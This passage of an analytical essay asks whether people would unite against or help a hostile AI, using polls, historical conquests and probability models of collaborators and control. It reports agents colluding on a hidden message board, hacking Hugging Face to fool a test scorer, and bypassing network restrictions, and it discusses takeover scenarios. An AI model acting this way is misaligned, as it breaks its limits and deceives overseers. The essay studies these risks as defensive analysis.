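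Jackson and colleagues' idea assumes that people treat the division between humans and machines as more important than divisions among humans, which they don't always do. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 people checked political claims for money and chose where to get information. They preferred an AI to a supporter of the other party (*d* = 0.47) and even to a supporter of their own (*d* = 0.23), although they recognized that all the sources were equally competent.

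Another 277 people sorted shapes, a task unrelated to politics. They still preferred the AI to an adviser from the other side, but only slightly (*d* = 0.19), and had no preference between the AI and an adviser from their own side. The researchers think people turn to AI because it seems neutral. When they modeled how participants reached their decisions, the preference seemed to come from doubts about the partisan advisers that built up while people were choosing, rather than from a bias they started with.

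An AI that was attacking people would not seem neutral for long. But many people might first hear that it was dangerous from a politician they despised, and ask the AI whether the politician was right.

In Marlena Fraune's *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), 81 people competed in mixed teams of humans and robots. They treated their own team better than the other team, and humans better than robots. But the team mattered more, so they treated robots on their own side better than humans on the other side. Fraune measured this partly by how loud a blast of noise they chose to give each player.

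These teams lasted only one game. A soldier or programmer who had worked with the same AI for years might feel more loyal to it. In most conflicts that loyalty would do no harm, because the AI would be serving the same side as its human teammates. It would become dangerous if the AI turned on people and its teammates believed that only their rivals had anything to fear.

### Outside enemies

Sociologists have long argued that an outside enemy pulls a group together. Arthur Stein reviewed the research in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that this happens only under certain conditions. The group must already have some cohesion, the threat must affect all its members alike, and acting together must offer some hope of dealing with it. The group also needs leaders who can enforce cohesion, particularly if some members don't feel threatened.

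Humanity has no government and only a weak sense of being one group, so by Stein's standards it is unlikely to unite against a shared threat. A single country is more likely to do so. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 90 percent within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Ukrainians broadly united against Russia's invasion in 2022.

But even within one country, a threat may not bring political opponents together. Rachel Myrick tested this for the United States in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), using speeches in Congress, opinion polls and an experiment that made a threat from China more vivid. Myrick found little sign that security threats reduce polarization. People's reactions mostly reflected existing political conflicts. A warning about AI during a bitter election campaign might therefore become a campaign issue.

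### The pandemic

The coronavirus endangered people in every country and had no human supporters, so it should have been close to an ideal common enemy. At first it did bring some people together. In *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (2021), Damien Bol and colleagues used a survey that happened to be running in 15 Western European countries in March 2020. People who answered after their country's lockdown began reported more trust in their government than those who had answered just before.

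In the United States, Republicans and Democrats had already divided over the pandemic. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in the same month for *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Republicans were less worried than Democrats and less likely to follow official health advice, but more likely to support restrictions on international trade and travel. Party predicted behavior and opinions more consistently than anything else the researchers measured.

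In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people in 14 rich countries whether the coronavirus outbreak had left their country more united or more divided. The typical country was almost evenly split, but 72 percent of Danes said their country was more united and 77 percent of Americans said theirs was more divided. When Pew surveyed a slightly larger set of countries the following spring, about six in ten people said their country was more divided, as did almost nine in ten Americans.

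Countries also looked after themselves first. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, while one of the poorest countries had given 25 doses.

The pandemic did not harm everyone equally. Old people were far more likely to die than young people, and shop workers could not stay at home as office workers could. Governments also argued about where the virus had come from and who was to blame. A hostile AI would be a harder test of unity in one respect, because unlike a virus, it could offer one country better terms than its neighbor.

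Judging by this research and the history, people are most likely to unite when they agree on who is attacking them, when the harm falls on nearly everyone, when they think a joint response could work, and when they trust whoever leads it.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 the public saw a small example of AI systems acting against people's wishes, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents, supposed to be working separately, used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's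 automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

This fell far short of an attempt to take power. Nothing in the summary suggests that the agents looked for human helpers, so nobody had to choose between them and other people. But AI systems had worked together and broken into another company. OpenAI said such attacks would become "more commonplace" as models got better at hacking, in a statement that Rowe (2026) quoted on 22 July in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*.

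### Public opinion before and after

Many people were already afraid of AI, but few treated it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, about a month before the break-in. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Most of that group, 25 percent of all voters, did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2 percent of all voters who thought extinction likely and did rank AI there.

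Several pollsters asked about AI both before and after the break-in. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the longest series, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares September with March. Other polls asked, in different words, whether AI was moving too fast. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from around the start of February. YouGov (2026) polled Americans on 25–27 July, within days of the first news reports. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center.

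| Question | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| Wants more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | about the same as after (March) | 53% (September) |
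| AI is moving too fast (three different pollsters) | 60% (about February) | 63% (July), 64% (October) |

People's opinions of AI hardly changed, but many more came to see it as a political priority. The break-in does not fully explain that rise. In Navigator Research's August poll, its first after the news, the share of Americans choosing AI as a priority was only four points higher than in December, and it rose more over the next two months. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that by then agents run by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organizations' systems, and leading figures in the industry had called for a slower pace. Candidates were also campaigning on data centers. Even in October, 61 percent of Americans chose inflation and the cost of living as a priority, almost three times as many as chose AI.

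The concern extended beyond the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain.

But these polls measured alarm about AI, not unity. None of those in the table asked whether the break-in had made Americans feel closer to each other, to the other party or to people in rival countries. Asking that before and after an incident would test the optimists' view much better.

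### Agreement and division between the parties

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about controlling AI. Three months after the break-in, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57 percent did. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

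Liberals and conservatives, however, now differ more in how much they worry about the danger itself. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. By 2026, after three years of AI progress, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned.

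The most likely reason is that people adopt the views of politicians they trust, as Myrick's results would suggest, and President Trump had become a champion of AI. YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, so some of the gap may have opened before July. The gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growing threat brings political opponents together on its own, though it does not show that the break-in divided people.

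### Companies and governments

Some companies responded as if the threat was real. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to moderate the pace of AI development. Later that month, OpenAI found that one of its agents had bypassed its internet restrictions. The company stopped training its most capable models while it checked new network controls, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). This was a sacrifice, because a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, but OpenAI also had its own systems and reputation to protect.

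METR wanted a more permanent system, in which companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). This would help people agree on what had happened and why, which they would need to do quickly in a worse attack.

Trump, however, rejected calls for a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". But in RAND's exercises, people playing the president's advisers saw China as a necessary partner once they knew that AI agents were to blame. The cases are very different, since the RAND scenario involved deaths and an attack that was still spreading. Still, Trump's reaction suggests that a limited incident can strengthen the urge to beat a rival. The public seems less concerned about this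 race. In the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half said competing with China was highly important, far below the share who said so about human control.

Other politicians wanted to restrain the industry, and some in Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

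### How far the conditions for unity were met

Investigators quickly established that OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in, but people can still disagree about who is to blame. In its lawsuit, California holds the company responsible. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. Most of the first group presumably see another human as the enemy. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

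Most people lost nothing in the break-in. They could read about it, agree it was alarming, and go back to using a chatbot made by the same company. Their reaction to it is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if an AI shut down their water supply.

People seemed to think something could be done. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked separately what American AI companies should do next, 30 percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred a slowdown. Such measures might prevent an attack but would be of little use after one had started.

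Trust in leaders was the weakest point. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either party was better at it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. Some of this distrust predated the break-in. In an NBC News poll taken around the start of March, a third of voters said that both parties were inadequate on AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters doubted that the federal government can regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened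 by artificial intelligence*.

An open attack would make it much easier for people to agree on the enemy, and far more people would suffer. But a hostile AI could spare some countries or groups so that the harm wasn't shared equally. It could also encourage the suspicion that a human rival was behind the attack.

People might still distrust their leaders after an attack. Approval of a leader can soar in a crisis, as Bush's did in 2001, but many Americans would remember that their government had played down the danger from AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts, more than chose any other group. Those experts might be best placed to confirm that an attack was real and identify who was behind it. But they could not order a data center to shut down, and would have to persuade officials whom much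 of the public distrusts.

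## How many defectors would be enough?

Even a united public that trusted its leaders would include some people willing to help a hostile AI. How many would be enough would depend on what the AI needed. If it needed crowds, voters or soldiers, it would have to win over some percentage of the population, but very few people might be enough if it needed something that one official or engineer could do.

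### Mass support

The best-known estimate of how many people a mass movement needs comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with large aims such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. Chenoweth later noticed that governments fell whenever at least 3.5 percent of the population joined a single peak event, usually a mass demonstration.

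The 3.5 percent figure covers only people seen at a demonstration, according to Commons Library, an online collection for activists. Many more usually support the movement from home, and nobody knows how much support a movement needs overall. In a country of 60 million, 3.5 percent would be 2.1 million demonstrators. The campaign to keep GPT-4o, which asked for far less than surrender to an AI, never came near that number.

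Movements can fail with more than 3.5 percent of the population taking part and succeed with less. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, points out that a movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6 percent of the population had taken part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth thinks that organization, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and movements often need them before they can draw that many people.

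Mass protest may also have lost much of its power. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1900 to 2019, found that mass movements clearly helped turn dictatorships into democracies from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect before or after. It also cites Chenoweth's finding that the success rate of nonviolent movements fell from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010. The paper's data include any movement with at least 1,000 participants, so it did not test the 3.5 percent threshold.

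Protest works partly because rulers need other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't harm its police and soldiers too much, or the groups they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would weaken that check. A crowd might therefore have some effect when pressing a human government to accept an AI's terms, but very little when protesting against an AI that already ran the army and the power stations.

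### Helpers in pivotal positions

The number of helpers in pivotal positions is a product of four things:

adults × share willing × share of the willing who act × share in pivotal positions

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 of 6 billion adults were willing to help the AI. That would be 6 million people. If 1 in 10 of them acted on it, there would be 600,000 active helpers. If 1 in 10,000 of those helpers held a pivotal position, that would be 60 people.

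If loyalty, stigma and fear of punishment then cut willingness by 90 percent, 6 would be left. That would be a huge success for almost any campaign to change people's behavior, but it would change the outcome only if the AI needed more than 6 helpers and no more than 60.

If the AI needed only one helper, willingness to help would have to fall much further to leave it with none. When people decide independently and the average number of helpers is *n*, the chance that there are none is about e^(−n). The other figures stay the same in this table.

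| Share of adults willing | Average number of helpers in pivotal positions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in a million | 0.06 | 6% |

On these figures, the AI would have a nearly even chance of finding a helper even if 99,999 out of every 100,000 people refused.

But the share of people willing to defect is only one of the numbers being multiplied. Cutting the number of pivotal positions by 90 percent would help just as much as cutting willingness by 90 percent. It is probably also easier, because a government can change a rule that lets one person make a dangerous decision alone, but it can't order people to feel loyal.

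The calculation also assumes that people in pivotal positions are as likely to help as everyone else. Employers check the backgrounds of people in some sensitive jobs, which should make those people less likely to defect. But Kulveit expects the pressure to welcome AI successors to be greatest among the people who build AI, and some of them would hold pivotal positions in a conflict with it. If people in such positions were five times as willing to help as the public, the example would give 300 helpers instead of 60.

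Nobody knows any of the three fractions to within a factor of ten. If all three estimates were ten times too high, the average number of helpers would be 0.06, and if all three were ten times too low, it would be 60,000. So the example can't predict how many people would defect, and is useful mainly for seeing which changes would matter.

Even 60 helpers might achieve less than one would expect. They would be scattered across countries and professions, and most would probably hold positions irrelevant to what the AI needed at any given time. The AI would also have to find them before anyone else did.

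### When several people must agree

Many institutions don't let one person take a dangerous step alone. Suppose that an act needs the consent of three people, that 1 person in 1,000 is willing, and that each one's willingness has nothing to do with the others'. The chance that all three are willing is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

If 10,000 posts each allowed one person to act alone, about ten would be held by someone willing to defect. If each post instead required a team of three to act together, the chance that all three members of even one team were willing would be about 1 in 100,000. No plausible campaign of persuasion or punishment could reduce the danger by that much.

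However, people who work together are rarely independent in this way, because one of them might recruit the others. Suppose a willing team member approaches two colleagues, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing. Any of the three could be the one who starts, so the chance of a fully willing team rises to about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 times higher than before.

Recruiting is also dangerous for the recruiter. In this example, 99 out of 100 attempts end with at least one colleague refusing, and anyone who refuses has learned of the plan. The protection depends on whether those who refuse also report what they heard. Some might keep quiet out of friendship or fear of revenge, as villagers do in the contested zones Kalyvas describes.

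Shared circumstances can break independence even if nobody recruits anyone. Colleagues often hear the same news and obey the same boss, and an AI could threaten all of them at once. Suppose that in 1 institution out of 200, conditions are so bad that a fifth of the staff would help the AI, and that nobody elsewhere would. The average is still 1 person in 1,000. But the chance that a randomly chosen team of three is entirely willing becomes

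1/200 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25,000

That is 40,000 times higher than one in a billion, although the population is no more disloyal than before. A survey that measured only average willingness would miss the difference. Despair could produce clusters like this, and so could a respected leader who told everyone to cooperate, as Pétain did in France.

The gain from shared consent also disappears if the second and third people approve whatever the first proposes. The rule protects mainly against disloyalty. Loyalty to humanity won't help if someone has deceived all three about what they are approving.

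Requiring several people to agree on a defensive decision can help the AI. If three people must all approve an emergency shutdown, any one of them can block it. If 1 person in 1,000 is willing to help the AI, the chance that at least one of the three is a collaborator is about 3 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 if a single person decides. The unanimity rule in Park and Tegmark's model gives a collaborator the same veto. It would make sense to require several consents for steps that could help a hostile AI and fewer for steps that would stop it, though a shutdown that anyone could order would cause other problems.

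Automation could remove the need for many of these consents. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how a small group might seize power, says that even dictators now rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. It warns that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to do without them, even in an established democracy. The report is about human plotters, most likely the heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials, but the same change would help a hostile AI. If software that did whatever the AI wanted took over the work of two people in a team of three, the chance of a willing team in the original example would rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

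### Would an AI need human helpers at all?

Karnofsky's argument about numbers suggests it might not. The several hundred million copies he estimates would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel and more than a hundred times the American armed forces, including reserves. They would equal roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions. They could also work out how to run more copies on the same machines, and the extra copies could do more of this research. Karnofsky thinks their economy could end up at least as large as the human one.

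Karnofsky's argument depends on two important assumptions. He assumes that the AIs would work together against people, and leaves the reasons for another essay. He also takes his numbers from a report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run a system with human abilities. He calls the example simplified, and if a system needed much more computing power to run, there would be far fewer copies of it.

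If Karnofsky is right, an AI's need for human helpers would shrink as it grew. He sees human allies as only one of several ways it might survive, even in the vulnerable early period. An AI that had secured its own computers, factories and weapons could win even if every human refused to help it.

The number of defectors would therefore decide the outcome only if the AI's strength fell within a certain range. A very weak AI would lose even with thousands of helpers, and a very strong one would win with none. Between those extremes, a few defectors might change who wins. The range could be wide if AI systems spend years able to plan and persuade but unable to keep power stations running or repair their own machines. It could be narrow if their abilities grow quickly or if companies have already given them control of factories and robots. Loyalty would protect people much more in the first case.

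### Three conquests

Kokotajlo argues that the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso show that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else put together. By his account, Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, killed him and then took the capital with help from some Inca generals. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he too depended on allies he found in local conflicts.

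None of the three had overwhelming technology. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. If so, an AI might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at choosing allies and knowing when it could break its word. It would not need miraculous weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything.

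Kokotajlo denies that he picked out lucky cases, on the grounds that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all came from the same small part of Europe at about the same time. After thinking of the first two, he predicted that there would be others like them, and then found Afonso. But he was still looking for successes. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquerors, he guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Without a count of failures, nobody can say how often a small force with local allies wins.

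The conquests were also incomplete. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, turned on them and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. Afonso tried to conquer only ports, which the Portuguese could hold with ships, forts and relatively few men.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico allows a rough comparison between one person in a pivotal position and a large number of allies. Cortés first took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him, which let a few hundred Spaniards hold a city of more than 200,000 people. Under a broad definition, the emperor was a knowing collaborator because he gave orders for his captors, though he was hardly a willing one. By July 1520, however, the city was rebelling, the emperor was dead and the Spanish had to fight their way out with heavy losses.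 They won the following year with an army of at least 80,000 local warriors.

### What the Tlaxcalans wanted

In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo agrees that the Spanish could not have won without local allies, but he calls it a myth that those allies were traitors to their people. The most important ally, Tlaxcala, was a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It also fought the Spanish in September 1519 before joining them.

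Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* suggests that the Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as one more force that could help them get what they wanted. They added between 10,000 and 20,000 warriors to Cortés's small force and first used the alliance against Cholula, an enemy city, where they killed thousands. At that point, the Tlaxcalans may have been using Cortés as much as he was using them.

Carballo thinks the allies misjudged the bargain because they expected the Spanish to behave like a Mesoamerican power. A victorious city usually demanded tribute and recognition and left local politics and religion alone, but Spain was starting to build an empire that ruled directly. People dealing with an AI could make a similar mistake. A government might treat it as another great power that would take its share and then leave everyone alone, when nothing in its aims required it to stop there.

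The Tlaxcalans had a favored status under Spanish rule, including some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. To defend that status, they told the Spanish king that they had been loyal all along. One of their illustrated histories shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys, while a map by the neighboring Otomi shows Spanish horsemen cutting off heads. The surviving records therefore probably make the alliance look more willing than it was.

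One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on the historian Matthew Restall, argues that the Spanish still needed cooperation long after the fighting ended, because they left most local rulers in place at first and worked through existing systems of tribute and forced labor.

The history therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small outside force can win by exploiting divisions, but it gives much less support to the idea that a handful of traitors can hand over a society. If central Mexico had 5 million people (an assumed figure, since Kokotajlo says only "several million"), the warriors at the final assault would have been between 1.6 and 4 percent of them. The share who fought would then be about as large as Chenoweth's figure for the share who demonstrate.

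The closest modern equivalent would be a country that allied with the AI. Very few of its people might want the AI to win, but soldiers and officials could still follow their government out of habit, fear of punishment or hatred of a neighboring country. A few leaders could then bring over millions of people who would never have defected individually. Nobody could predict this by counting private sympathizers.

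### What defenders could do

People fighting a hostile AI would probably have AI systems of their own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that people with well-aligned AI could copy most of the strategies open to a misaligned AI. If so, the side that started with more resources should usually stay ahead, and a few defectors would matter less. Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail.

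The defenders' AI systems might not be loyal. Karnofsky considers the objection that AI in the hands of many companies and governments would create a balance of power, and replies that this would not help if the AIs cooperated with each other against people. Hundreds of agents did cooperate in the break-in of July 2026, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show that rival companies' systems would do the same. Even so, defenders who couldn't tell which systems to trust might have to switch them all off and face the hostile one without them.

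Defenders could also use AI to search for collaborators, but rare offenders are hard to find without accusing innocent people. In the first example, 600,000 people hold pivotal positions and 60 of them are helping the AI. A test that was 99 percent accurate for both groups would catch about 59 of the 60. It would also flag about 6,000 innocent people, so only about 1 in 100 of those flagged would be guilty. Removing everyone flagged could do more damage than the collaborators would, and treating them all as traitors would repeat some of the injustices of the postwar purges.

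Even so, if the AI needs help for a long time, defenders don't have to find every helper immediately. Suppose each helper has a 20 percent chance of being exposed each month, and exposed helpers can do no more harm. After six months, about 16 of the original 60 would still be active. If the AI had started with only 6, one or two would be left. If exposures were independent, a plan that needed ten particular people to stay hidden for six months would have less than a two in a million chance of working.

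Exposing a collaborator does much less good when they have to act only once, because even if they are in custody the next morning, the damage is already done. Defenders would be safer if the decisions that could do the most harm took effect slowly and could be reversed, because a colleague would then have time to notice and object. Such delays are expensive in ordinary times, and companies competing to build and use AI have strong reasons to remove them.
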